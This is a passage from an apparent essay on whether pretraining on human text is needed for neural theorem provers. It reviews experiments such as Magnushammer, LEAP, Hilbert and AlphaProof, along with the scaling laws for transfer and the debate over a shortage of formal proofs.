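If pretraining mainly makes up for a shortage of formal data, its benefit should shrink as that data grows. *Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2023) tested this in Isabelle. Its network ranks the facts in Isabelle's library by how useful they look for the current goal, a task called premise selection, but does not write proofs. A program gives the top facts to standard tactics, and a theorem counts as proved if one of them finishes it in a single step.

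The team trained a network of 38 million weights on different fractions of 4.4 million examples, each pairing a goal with a fact that helped prove it. Some versions started from random weights, while others were first pretrained on code from GitHub and papers from arXiv, with no general web text.

| Training examples used | From scratch | Pretrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 4,000) | 16.8% | 39.2% | 22.4 |
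| 1% | 29.0% | 47.7% | 18.7 |
| 10% | 48.5% | 53.2% | 4.7 |
| 100% (4.4 million) | 53.0% | 56.3% | 3.3 |

The benefit of pretraining fell from 22 points to 3. In the middle of the range, pretraining helped about as much as having ten times as many examples. A pretrained network with 10% of the examples matched a from-scratch network with all of them, and one with 1% nearly matched a from-scratch network with 10%.

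Only 1.1 million of those examples came from proofs written by people. The other 3.3 million came from Sledgehammer, Isabelle's standard automatic tool, which looked for alternative proofs of the same steps. This took about 17 years of processor time, spread over many machines. A from-scratch solver can therefore make up for much of its missing pretraining with machine-generated data, at least on this task.

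Premise selection is easier than writing proofs in one respect, because the network only has to choose among existing facts and never has to invent an expression like the 4 + 1 in the Metamath example. GPT-f had to invent expressions, and its larger network still gained 11 points from pretraining after training on about 3 million human proof steps. Size may also explain part of the difference, since GPT-f's larger network had 18 times as many weights.

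In *Magnushammer*, as in GPT-f, pretraining helped larger networks more. With all the training data, it added only 0.8 points to a network of 19 million weights and 3.7 points to one twice as large. Networks trained from scratch stopped improving at around 52%, whether they had 19 million or 44 million weights. The largest pretrained network, with 86 million weights, reached 57.0%. A network trained from scratch may need more data before it benefits from extra weights.

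### What carries over

The ablations show that pretraining helps, but not what the network learns from it. It might learn syntax (such as closing every bracket it opens), what names refer to, or habits of inference that apply to both formal and informal mathematics.

All three could apply to one of GPT-f's training examples, which Polu and Sutskever picked at random. The goal contains the expression `f e. ( J Homeo K )`, which means that f is a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse, between the spaces J and K. The network has to show that the points f sends into an open set of K form an open set of J. The correct step introduces a new expression, `f e. ( J Cn K )`, which means that f is continuous. The goal then splits into three easier ones: that f is continuous, that the set in K is open, and that these two facts imply the result.

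A network has to know the syntax to write that step in Metamath. Knowing that "Homeo" and "Cn" abbreviate "homeomorphism" and "continuous" would let it use what it had read about them elsewhere. Topology textbooks make this inference constantly, so a network that had read them might already be inclined to try continuity. A network trained from scratch has to learn all of this from Metamath proofs.

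Polu and Sutskever accepted that most of what transfers might be shallow and syntactic. They argued that some of it is deeper, because pretraining on WebMath helped more than pretraining on GitHub code alone. But the gap was only about one percentage point at each model size, or 10 to 12 theorems out of 1,000. It could also be explained by WebMath teaching the network more mathematical names.

*Magnushammer* offers some evidence that general knowledge of language and code helps a little beyond word matching, but that training on formal proofs helps much more. Standard search methods, which look for words shared by a goal and a fact, proved 31% to 32% of the theorems. OpenAI's general-purpose text-embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, reached 36.1% without any training on this task. The fully trained Magnushammer reached 59.5%.

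### Pretraining on data with no human content

Researchers can test the role of inference habits by pretraining on data that contains no facts or meaningful names. Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *LIME*, built such data from random strings. Each example has a rule, a list of substitutions, and the result of applying them:

```
Rule:           A * A + B = C
Substitutions:  A is a,  B is b,  C is d + e
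Result:         a * a + b = d + e
```

The network is given two of these and has to produce the third. The strings need not be true or even make sense as mathematics. The team also changed the symbols from one example to the next, so the network could not learn a meaning for any of them. Before moving on to real formal mathematics, they threw away what the network had learned about individual symbols and kept only the layers that process them.

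About two hours of this training on a single graphics processor raised the share of exactly correct first guesses from 20.4% to 26.9% on a test that asks for a missing intermediate statement in an Isabelle proof. On a similar prediction test in Lean, the share rose from 15.5% to 29.8%. These scores measure correct predictions rather than finished proofs, so they can't be compared with GPT-f's.

The gains suggest that pretraining does more than supply facts and vocabulary, but they may not come from general habits of inference. Recovering the substitutions from a rule and its result is almost exactly what a Metamath user does when matching a theorem to a goal. On the Isabelle test, pretraining on this task alone gave 26.7%, nearly as much as mixing all three tasks. But matching does not supply new expressions, such as the 4 + 1 in the proof that 3 + 2 = 5. *LIME* may have taught its networks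 the mechanics of handling symbols, with the more creative part of proving learned in later training.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used other artificial data that has less to do with proofs. They first trained a network of 1 billion weights on formal languages, which are sets of strings generated by strict rules. The network then learned English to the same standard with a third fewer tokens overall than it would have needed without this stage. Some parts of the network that formed during the artificial stage remained important for English grammar.

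Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, looked more closely at why this works. They trained small networks on the output of simple programs, such as sequences of balanced brackets or lists with the repeats removed. Pretraining on brackets raised a network's accuracy at finding a requested item in a long list from about 10% to 98%. A prover needs a similar ability to look back and find the right hypothesis.

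The benefit vanished when the team shuffled the symbols in the practice sequences, and largely disappeared when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer. The networks had therefore learned something from the structure of the data, and had not merely started with weights of a convenient size.

The team then tried artificial data as a warm-up for ordinary pretraining. To reach the same loss, the warmed-up networks needed 45% less general web text, 33% less code and 14% less mathematics. The saving on mathematics may have been smaller because the data came from a DeepMind collection that Wu and colleagues describe as synthetic and focused on calculations with concrete numbers. A program had already generated that data by rule, so the networks may have learned little new from the warm-up. Neither this experiment nor the one on formal languages tested theorem proving.

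Artificial data suits a self-ignorant prover because brackets and random strings contain no information about people or AI systems. It is also very easy to generate. But Jiang and colleagues found that 2 to 4 million tokens were enough for a clear benefit and that more did not always help. GPT-f still improved with training on WebMath after 260 billion tokens of web text, so human writing probably teaches things that data from simple programs doesn't. A prover trained from scratch would have to learn those things from another source, such as the PACT exercises, machine-generated proofs or its own successful attempts.

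## How does informal mathematics help a system find formal proofs?

Pretraining on human text changes a network's weights before it attempts any problem. Informal mathematics can help again while a system is searching for a proof. The system can plan the argument in words, split the problem into smaller claims called *lemmas*, recall known theorems that apply, and invent an expression that the goal does not contain.

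### From a draft to a formal proof

Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) introduced a method that combines all four in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*. They tested it in Isabelle on miniF2F, a set of 488 high-school competition problems. One of these problems, the first from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n, meaning that the greatest common divisor (gcd) of the numerator and denominator is 1.

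Minerva, a language model that Google had trained on mathematical text, drafted a short informal proof that uses division with remainder twice. OpenAI's code model Codex then rewrote the draft as a formal *sketch*, a list of claims in Isabelle with a gap for each claim's proof. The team had not tuned Codex for this and only showed it three worked examples.

```
Goal:     gcd(21n + 4, 14n + 3) = 1
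Claim 1:  21n + 4 = 1 * (14n + 3) + (7n + 1)
Claim 2:  14n + 3 = 2 * (7n + 1) + 1
Claim 3:  gcd(7n + 1, 1) = 1
Claim 4:  gcd(21n + 4, 14n + 3) = 1
```

An automated prover filled the gaps by trying eleven standard tactics and then Sledgehammer. A standard tactic immediately proved each of the first three claims. The fourth needed eleven facts from Isabelle's library, which Sledgehammer found. The draft supplied the plan, the claims and the expression 7n + 1, which does not appear in the goal.

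A human-written proof of the same problem did not lead to a formal proof. Jiang and colleagues suspect that people leave gaps too large for an automated prover to fill, while some of a model's many drafts take smaller steps.

When this system couldn't fill a gap in a sketch, it discarded the sketch and tried another, up to 100 per problem. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that pairs a general model with a specialised Lean prover and repairs sketches. When Lean rejects a sketch, the general model uses the error message to revise it. When the prover can't prove a lemma, the general model checks whether the lemma is true as written. It may be false because a hypothesis is missing, or because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so that 2 − 3 is 0. If the lemma looks sound, the general model tries to write a short proof itself. If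 that fails, it splits the lemma again, up to five levels deep.

### Planning the proof in words

Jiang and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time to see how much each contributed.

| Version | Solved (244 test problems) |
|---|---|
| Automated prover alone | 20.9% |
| Complete proofs by Codex from people's drafts, no automated prover | 30.3% |
| Sketches without informal drafts | 34.0% |
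| Sketches from the largest Minerva model's drafts | 38.9% |
| Sketches from people's drafts | 39.3% |

The full system beat the automated prover by 18.4 points. The informal drafts added 5.3 of those points, or about 13 problems, and the other 13.1 remained without any draft. Some of the 13.1 may come from having 100 attempts. Isabelle sketches also read much like ordinary proofs, so writing them may have served as planning for Codex.

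A draft could help even if it was wrong. The team read 50 of Minerva's drafts that had led to formal proofs and found errors in 21 of them, five of which only restated the conclusion. In 13 of the 21 cases, the automated prover had found a proof more or less unaided, and in the other eight, Codex had corrected or skipped the mistake. Good drafts seem to have mattered more on harder problems. Of the 27 problems the automated prover could not solve alone, 21 had entirely correct drafts.

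Planning also improved results in later tests. The small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 7 billion weights, can reason step by step before writing a proof or write the proof directly. Varambally and colleagues list its miniF2F scores as 82.0% with reasoning and 75.0% without, both after 8,192 attempts per problem. The comparison is not quite even, because reasoning takes more computing per attempt.

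*LAMP* tested a separate planner on 90 theorems about sequences of symbols, a subject missing from Mathlib. One agent chooses a proof technique and names the lemmas to use, and another writes the Lean code. When a single agent did both jobs with the same underlying model, it proved roughly 11 fewer theorems, a drop of about 12 percentage points. Numina-Lean-Agent gained much more from informal planning and checking, but its team used a second model for that work.

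A plan may be of little use to a model that cannot carry it out in Lean. *LEAP* tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60 olympiad-style problems, with and without a correct informal proof of each. With 128 attempts per problem and no chance to revise, Gemini solved 20.0% of the easier half and 3.3% of the harder half, whether or not it had the informal proof. Turning the argument into valid Lean was a bigger obstacle for Gemini than finding the argument.

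### Splitting the problem and correcting errors

LEAP uses informal mathematics to find formal proofs without a specialised prover. It first has Gemini write an informal proof, translate it into Lean and revise it using Lean's error messages. If this fails, Gemini writes an informal plan that reduces the goal to lemmas, then a Lean sketch that proves the goal assuming the lemmas are true. Once Lean accepts the sketch, LEAP treats each lemma the same way. It stores the lemmas in a shared graph, so a lemma proved for one part of the problem is available to the others.

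With this system, Gemini solved 42 of the 60 problems, or 70%, in up to two runs each. It also solved all 12 problems from Putnam 2025, though Gemini alone solved none of them in 128 attempts each. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro after that contest, so the model might have seen some informal solutions.

The tests in *LEAP* give a rough idea of where the gain came from:

| What Gemini could do | Easier half (30) | Harder half (30) |
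|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on average | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| 128 separate attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| One attempt with up to 20 revisions | 36.6% | not reported |
| Split problems into lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| Split problems and share lemmas | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Twenty revisions improved results more than 128 fresh attempts did. The revised attempts may also have started from an informal proof, as LEAP's direct attempts normally do, but this probably explains little of the gain, because a correct informal proof had not helped Gemini in single attempts. Splitting produced the largest gain, but it also gave the system far more computing time. None of these tests removed the informal plan while keeping the rest, so we cannot tell from them how much the plan helped the system choose good lemmas.

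Splitting a goal into lemmas only helps if the lemmas are easier to prove than the goal, and Lean can't check that. LEAP therefore has a language model review each proposed split. Without this reviewer, LEAP failed on problem A5 of Putnam 2025 in all eight runs, whereas the full system needed two runs to solve it. In one failed run, it expanded a definition and then reversed the expansion, producing a lemma identical to the original statement. Lean accepted the step because it was logically valid, and the system looped until it ran out of budget.

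Varambally and colleagues also found a large benefit from splitting. Their specialised prover alone solved 75% of the miniF2F test problems with four attempts at each. With two levels of splitting and help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system solved 98.4%.

Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a simpler system to find out which parts matter most. Claude Opus 4.5 writes a proof, Lean checks it, and Claude revises it for up to 50 rounds, with no separate planning stage. The team added one component at a time and tested the system on 100 problems from PutnamBench. Lean's feedback gave the largest improvement, followed by memory and then search tools. Memory worked best when Claude kept short notes on what it had learned from failed attempts.

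The finished minimal agent solved 54.7% of PutnamBench in one run. Given only the Lean statements, it proved 59 of LeanCat's 100 theorems. The best agent in the original study proved 24, with at most four rounds. But the minimal agent could search the web, where it may have found informal proofs of some textbook theorems.

### Recalling known theorems

Search tools can use informal language to find formal theorems. In Hilbert, the general model writes five queries about what might help prove a goal. A search program compares the queries with English descriptions of Mathlib's theorems and returns the closest matches, and the general model keeps the relevant ones. Searching this way raised the miniF2F score only from 97.9% to 99.2%, but there was little room left to improve. It also cut the average number of calls to the general model from 862 to 548 on problems that needed splitting.

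Requena and colleagues found that misremembered and misused Mathlib theorems were the largest source of errors before they added search. A model may know the right theorem from a textbook and still get its Lean name wrong. Memory and search together cut naming errors by 53%.

Recall matters more when a subject is missing from the library the model has learned. *LAMP* puts the source code of the relevant definitions and lemmas into the model's prompt and gives it a searchable map of their dependencies. It proved 96.7% of the 90 theorems in its test, compared with 58.9% for the same kind of general model without the system and between 1.1% and 8.9% for specialised provers. Removing the tools lowered the score by about 12 points. The team wrote both the library and the test, so the system may suit these theorems unusually well.

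This kind of recall does not always require natural language. Sledgehammer found the facts needed for the olympiad fraction problem without a language model, and Magnushammer chose library facts well even without pretraining when it had enough training examples.

### Inventing what the goal does not contain

One of LEAP's easier problems gives a sequence of integers c0, c1, c2 and so on, with c0 not zero. The task is to show that for some k, the polynomial c0 + c1x + … + ckx^k has fewer than k distinct real roots. A prover has to find a suitable k, and nothing in the goal suggests one. The sketch builds it from the first three coefficients:

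```
Define:  K = c1^2 - 2 * c0 * c2
Choose:  k = the larger of 2 and K + 1
Lemma:   if the polynomial has k distinct real roots, then k <= K
```

The chosen k is larger than K, so the polynomial can't have k distinct real roots. The lemma holds because the sum of 1/r² over the roots r equals K/c0², and the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means makes that sum at least k/c0². The rest is fairly routine once someone has thought of K.

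When a problem requires an answer, most benchmarks include it in the formal statement, which hides this difficulty. One olympiad problem is to find every x for which the square root of √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) exceeds 1/2. The answer is every x from −1 up to, but not including, 1 − √127/32. A person has to work out that upper bound, but a prover is usually given it in the formal statement. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed such answers from miniF2F and another collection, and used the existing versions of PutnamBench and CombiBench that omit them.

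They then compared ways of supplying the missing answer. In one, the specialised prover Goedel-Prover-V2 had to find the answer and prove it. In another, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved the problem in words, checked its reasoning and filled in the answer. Goedel-Prover-V2 then wrote the proof. The counts below include problems that required only a proof.

| Benchmark | Prover alone | General model finds the answer first | Answer supplied |
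|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (244) | 57 | 201 | 215 |
| PutnamBench (660) | 23 | 36 | 43 |
| CombiBench (100) | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| FIMO (149) | 3 | 3 | 4 |

On miniF2F, informal reasoning recovered nearly all the performance the prover had lost. It made no difference on CombiBench and FIMO, where the prover solved few problems even when given the correct answer. Asking gpt-oss-120b to find the answer and write it into Lean in one step led to only 38 solved problems on miniF2F, so it seems important to finish the informal reasoning first.

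The comparison probably exaggerates the prover's weakness. Liu and colleagues think Goedel-Prover-V2 had not trained on statements with a missing answer, and it sometimes copied the problem's conditions into the blank instead of solving the problem. A narrow solver trained on such problems might do better. The problems and their answers are also public, so gpt-oss-120b may have memorised some of them.

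### Could a narrow solver do the same?

Lean's error messages, splitting and shared lemmas don't depend on English, so a solver trained from scratch could use them too. If they account for most of the gain, it could get most of that gain without informal mathematics. The minimal agent's success without a separate planner supports this view, as do the 13 points that remained when Jiang and colleagues removed the informal drafts. Even the judgement LEAP's reviewer makes may not need words, since GPT-f learned from its own searches to estimate whether a goal was provable.

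But a model also has to know how to use feedback. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved three of the 30 easier problems with 128 separate attempts, but only two when *LEAP* gave it one attempt with up to 20 revisions. Gemini improved from six to eleven. A specialised prover may still be able to learn this skill. Varambally and colleagues report that Goedel-Prover-V2, using the self-correction method it was trained on, solved 92.6% of miniF2F with 1,024 attempts, slightly more than with 8,192 attempts without correction.

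Hilbert's performance depended heavily on its general model. It solved 462 PutnamBench problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 88 with gpt-oss-120b, about as many as its prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, had solved by itself. Both versions used the same prover and the same procedure for splitting problems and correcting errors, so the procedure alone was not enough to improve much on the prover.

Gemini's advantage in Hilbert may have come from skills other than informal mathematics, because the general model also writes sketches in Lean, corrects errors and proves some lemmas. In *Discover and Prove*, gpt-oss-120b found the right answer to 86% of the PutnamBench problems that ask for one. This suggests that much of its trouble in Hilbert was with Lean, although a right answer can come with a bad proof.

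Requena and colleagues similarly found that Claude and Gemini models each solved about 5% of the problems in 20 attempts on their own, but that inside the minimal agent, Claude models proved about three times as many as Gemini models. Gemini often tried to load parts of Mathlib that were out of date or did not exist. These mistakes made up 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and 0.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. A narrow solver trained on the current library might avoid these errors without knowing any informal mathematics.

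A model keeps what it learned from informal text even when the informal step is removed from the search. Codex had trained on a large amount of internet data before it wrote sketches without drafts. In the minimal agent, Claude also reasons in words before each attempt, and raising the limit on this reasoning from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens helped as much as doubling the number of rounds. None of these experiments gave the same tools to a network trained from scratch, so they don't show whether such a network could learn to choose useful lemmas without human writing.

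## Is the shortage of formal proofs the main cause?

Mathematicians have written far more ordinary mathematics than formal mathematics. According to the scarcity explanation, this imbalance is the main reason pretraining won. On this view, a network could learn to prove theorems from formal proofs alone if it had enough of them, and human text helps only because it makes up for the shortage.

If the shortage of formal proofs is the main cause, pretraining should help less as formal data grows. Machine-made proofs should be as useful as human ones if they cover the same range of mathematics, and with enough of either, a network trained from scratch should catch up with a pretrained one. Magnushammer's results fit this pattern, because its gain from pretraining fell from 22 percentage points to 3 as its training data grew. But Magnushammer only had to choose useful facts, and writing whole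 proofs may need more.

### How much formal mathematics exists

The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page lists 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions by 588 contributors. Lean's website gives the library's length as nearly two million lines. At a generous 50 tokens per line, that is only about 100 million tokens, roughly 1/3,000 of the code and mathematics that DeepMind used to pretrain AlphaProof. GPT-f's Metamath data was larger, at about 1 billion tokens, but still tiny compared with the 260 billion tokens of web text used to pretrain the model.

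Formal mathematics has since become much more plentiful. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a single project working towards the classification of finite simple groups. The project already has more than 994,000 lines of Lean, over half of the 1.9 million reported for Mathlib in 2025. *OProver* (2026) presents a prover and its training collection, OProofs, which contains 6.86 million verified proofs of 1.77 million Lean statements. The collection comes to 51.8 billion tokens, although this count includes prompts and reasoning in words.

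These totals probably overstate how much a network could learn from the new proofs. A writer can shorten proofs by proving a recurring piece of argument once and reusing it. Aryal found that Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the shortening possible this way, while OpenAI's achieve only 31%. Mathlib also led among proofs that call no automated tactics, by 86% to 55%. A million lines of AI-written Lean may therefore contain more repetition than a million lines of Mathlib.

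These totals alone don't show whether pretraining now matters less. *OProver* continues the pretraining of an existing network on a mixture that is only about 30% Lean data, and the rest is mathematics, code and long chains of reasoning. The paper reports no comparison with a network trained from scratch on the same proofs.

### How much data is pretraining worth?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a way to measure pretraining in units of data. They trained networks of many sizes at OpenAI to predict Python code. Some networks started from random weights, and others first learned from English text or from an equal mix of English and code in other programming languages. The team then worked out how much extra Python a from-scratch network of the same size would have needed to predict Python as well as the pretrained one. They called this amount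 the *effective data transferred*, or D_T, and found that a simple formula described it when Python was scarce:

```
D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β
```

D_F is the amount of Python the pretrained network trained on, in characters. N is the number of weights, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The team fitted the other three numbers to their experiments:

| Pretraining text | k | α | β |
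|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half English, half code other than Python | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Take a network with 40 million weights that has learned from English and then sees 300,000 characters of Python:

```
N^β   = 40,000,000^0.38      = about 774
D_F^α = 300,000^0.18         = about 9.68
D_T   = 19,000 × 9.68 × 774  = about 142 million characters
D_T / D_F                    = about 475
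```

By the formula, learning English helped the network as much as adding about 475 times the Python it saw would have. The ratio is about 1,000 in the caption of the paper's graph of this case, so the formula is only a rough fit here.

With 100 times as much Python, or 30 million characters, the ratio drops to about 11. Each tenfold increase in Python divides the ratio by 6.6, because D_T grows much more slowly than D_F. The scarcity explanation predicts this decline. Pretraining on the mixture with other programming languages gives higher ratios, about 1,820 and 28 in the same two cases. Even so, Hernandez and colleagues concluded that training entirely on the target data is better where possible, since code in other languages was a poor replacement for Python.

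The formula also complicates the scarcity explanation. Larger networks gain more from pretraining, so pretraining's advantage can persist even as the supply of target data grows. A network with ten times as many weights gets 2.4 times as much transferred data. When Hernandez and colleagues enlarged their networks without adding Python data, those trained from scratch stopped improving, while pretrained ones kept getting better. GPT-f and Magnushammer showed similar patterns.

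GPT-f's larger network had 700 million weights, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has 671 billion. If the constants for English and Python also applied to proofs, formal data would have had to grow about 24-fold between the two to keep the value of pretraining, relative to that data, from rising. This calculation goes well beyond the sizes that the team tested, but it shows why pretraining can remain important even as formal data grows.

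When Python was plentiful, pretraining could even do harm. Networks of 1 million weights did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained networks failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the amount beyond which more Python barely helps a network of their size. Hernandez and colleagues called this *ossification*, meaning that pretraining may leave the weights in a state that later training can't easily change. They acknowledged that better training settings might fix it and that large networks might behave differently. In Go, data is also plentiful, since self-play supplies as many games as the computers can run, and the player that had never seen human games won.

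These experiments tested only the prediction of Python code, not proofs or reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) later studied transfer between ordinary-language datasets, so it doesn't settle the question for proofs either. The constants could be quite different for Lean.

Magnushammer's scores allow a rough check of the formula's shape. I estimate from them that a from-scratch network would have needed about 33 times as much data to match a pretrained one given 0.1% of the training examples, 9 times as much at 1%, and 10 times as much at 10%. The advantage fell at first and then levelled off, whereas under the Python formula it would fall more than sixfold with each tenfold increase in data. Scores at four data sizes can't establish a curve, but they give some reason to expect that pretraining loses its value more slowly in formal mathematics than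 in Python.

### How AlphaProof made its own data

AlphaProof is the best available test of how far machine-made data can replace human proofs. It was first trained on human text, but then learned mostly from proofs it had found itself.

Its main component is a network of 3 billion weights that reads the current goals in Lean, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and builds a tree of partial proofs, spending most of its effort on the promising branches. If a tactic splits a goal into several, the program concentrates on the part that looks hardest, because the proof fails if any part fails. The program measures a split proof by its longest branch instead of its total length, which rewards the network for dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

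The network was trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, repeated roughly 50 times. DeepMind removed all Lean code from this text to keep out formal proofs of the test problems. The corpus may have been broader than this description suggests, because Hubert and colleagues also mention a "broad web corpus" when they discuss possible leaks. The team then fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 pairs of goals and tactics from Mathlib. The tactics came to about 5 million tokens, so the earlier text was about 60,000 times as large.

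To learn from its own attempts, the network also needed problems, and people had written far fewer of those in Lean than in ordinary language. DeepMind turned to *autoformalization*, the machine translation of informal mathematics into a formal language. A simple example would be:

```
Informal:  The sum of two odd integers is even.
Lean:      theorem sum_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
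             Even (a + b)
```

Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro used these 50 as examples to write reasoning for the other translations, which gave the team about 7,000 training examples. The team fine-tuned a version of Gemini on them and had it translate problems that already had expert translations. A fast version of AlphaProof then tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the expert's. The team added the translations that passed to Gemini's training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

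The finished translator turned about 1 million informal problems into about 80 million Lean statements, mostly by translating each problem many times. Experts judged 60% of its translations correct in a test on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 64% in a test on 50 Putnam problems.

A faulty translation can still be useful practice, since AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove a statement. Suppose the translator takes a − b + b = a, which is true of integers, and states it for natural numbers. The new statement is false when a = 2 and b = 3, because Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, but finding the counterexample teaches the network something about subtraction in Lean.

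During reinforcement learning, a scheduling program chose statements for AlphaProof and assigned it at random to prove or disprove each one. The program favoured statements that AlphaProof had rarely tried or had solved only some of the time, and it allowed a longer search after each failure. The network learned only from successful attempts. Nine tenths of its training examples came from its own proofs and disproofs, and the rest came from Mathlib. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, the store of self-made examples held 60 million pairs of goals and tactics, 200 times as many as Mathlib had supplied.

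With the Python constants, a 200-fold increase in target data would cut the relative value of pretraining about 77-fold. Hubert and colleagues describe no run without pretraining in the main text or the Methods, so it is unknown whether anything like this happened in AlphaProof. They explain that they included pretraining as "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller formal datasets, but they did not test this.

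Pretraining may have mattered mainly at the start. A network that learns only from successes can't learn until it solves something. Pretraining and Mathlib together gave AlphaProof a network that could already solve some problems. A network trained from scratch might get its first successes from Mathlib alone, then catch up over millions of attempts. Or it might get stuck on easy problems because it never proposes the unusual expressions that harder ones need. Hubert and colleagues' results are compatible with both possibilities.

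### What AlphaProof achieved

When ordinary search could not solve a problem, DeepMind trained AlphaProof further on variants of it. Gemini generated most of the variants, given examples from a set of 791 problem-variant pairs. A variant could be a simpler or more general version of the problem, a lemma that might help, or an analogous problem. The best variants were used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, until there were hundreds of thousands for each problem. A copy of AlphaProof then trained on the problem and its variants together.

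Hubert and colleagues tested the system on miniF2F, on 258 past olympiad problems and on 189 Putnam problems that they had kept out of training. The table gives the average computing per problem in TPU days, where one TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

| Search or training per problem | miniF2F | Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
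| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the same Putnam problems, Kimina-Prover solved 1.6% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3%. AlphaProof solved several times as many even in two minutes, although it used an enormous amount of computing in training. Its miniF2F scores are harder to compare with those of other provers because DeepMind corrected errors in the problems before testing.

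AlphaProof's network learned something useful from its own proofs, beyond what it had picked up from human text and Mathlib. By the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of the olympiad problems with only 300 search steps each, and earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

DeepMind entered a version of AlphaProof in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and froze it before the problems came out. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof then ruled out many of the wrong ones within ten minutes each. It disproved 99% of them for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth.

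AlphaProof proved the two algebra problems and the number theory problem, but neither of the combinatorics problems. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, while human contestants have only hours. One of the three was the sixth problem, which only five human contestants had solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold.

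This result came from a prover with a fairly small network, and it supports the view that a system can produce most of the proofs it needs. It does not show that a system could do without human mathematics, because people wrote the million original problems, and a general model translated them, guessed the answers and wrote the variants.

### Proofs and problems

A shortage of proofs is therefore different from a shortage of problems. Once a program has a statement to work on, it can search for a proof and use Lean to check the result. AlphaProof did this with 80 million statements, which produced far more training data than Mathlib contains. But the program still needs statements worth proving, and Lean can't check whether a statement is worthwhile.

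In Go, self-play from the empty board leads to the positions that good players need to understand. Hubert and colleagues stress that proving has no such starting position. A program could apply rules of inference to the axioms at random and produce true statements forever, but most would be worthless, like x + 0 + 0 + 0 = x. Textbook exercises and competition problems are better practice because someone picked them for the ideas their solutions require.

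AlphaProof had proved or disproved all but a fraction of its 80 million statements by the end of its main training. The scheduling program gave low priority to statements that AlphaProof could already prove reliably and never repeated disproved ones, so the supply of useful practice was shrinking. Training on new variants then raised scores on the olympiad and Putnam problems by about 15 percentage points compared with a 12-hour search. But this training used 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as the search, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computing and not from the new problems.

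AlphaProof's results by subject also fit a shortage of good problems. The translator did much worse in combinatorics than in the other two olympiad subjects, and so did the prover:

| Subject | Correct translations | Olympiad problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 81.3% | 72.6% |
| Number theory | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics | 33.3% | 20.3% |

If only a third of the combinatorics translations were right, AlphaProof may have practised on many statements that did not capture the original problem. But combinatorics could be hard to express in Lean, which would hurt both systems. At the 2024 olympiad, DeepMind's experts failed to translate one of the two combinatorics problems during the first day. In a side experiment, the translator succeeded on three problems, the same three that AlphaProof proved.

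OProofs has a similar imbalance despite its millions of proofs. Some of its statements come from public Lean collections, and others are translations of material from web pages and code. Language models labelled each statement by subject and difficulty. Algebra accounts for 59.5% of the collection, while combinatorics, logic, probability, topology and computation together make up less than 7%. About 76% of the statements are at high-school level or below, and only 4.8% are at graduate level.

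*OProver* reports 93.3% on the high-school problems of miniF2F but only 11.3% on PutnamBench, with 32 attempts at each problem. Any prover would score lower on harder problems, so the gap doesn't prove that the training collection was inadequate. Still, millions of verified proofs were not enough for strong results at undergraduate level. The paper instead attributes the difficulty to a shortage of records showing how proofs fail and how a prover repairs them. OProofs contains 280,000 examples of such repairs. A solver trained from scratch could collect similar records from its own failed attempts, since Lean generates the error messages.

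A general model can also supply the problems without passing on what it has read about people or AI. AlphaProof's prover received Lean statements, not Gemini's training text. In principle, someone could remove the comments and revealing names from the same 80 million statements, then use them to train a network with random weights in the same loop. This would keep human judgement about which problems matter while leaving out nearly all human writing. Programs can invent useful problems in some narrow fields, as AlphaGeometry's did, but so far problems across a broad range of fields have come from people.

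### New definitions

The scarcity explanation works best when a prover can train on mathematics similar to what it will be given later. This was true of Magnushammer and, to a large extent, of AlphaProof. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed library of known concepts, whereas research keeps adding new ones. A newly defined object has no formal proofs about it, even if millions exist about other things.

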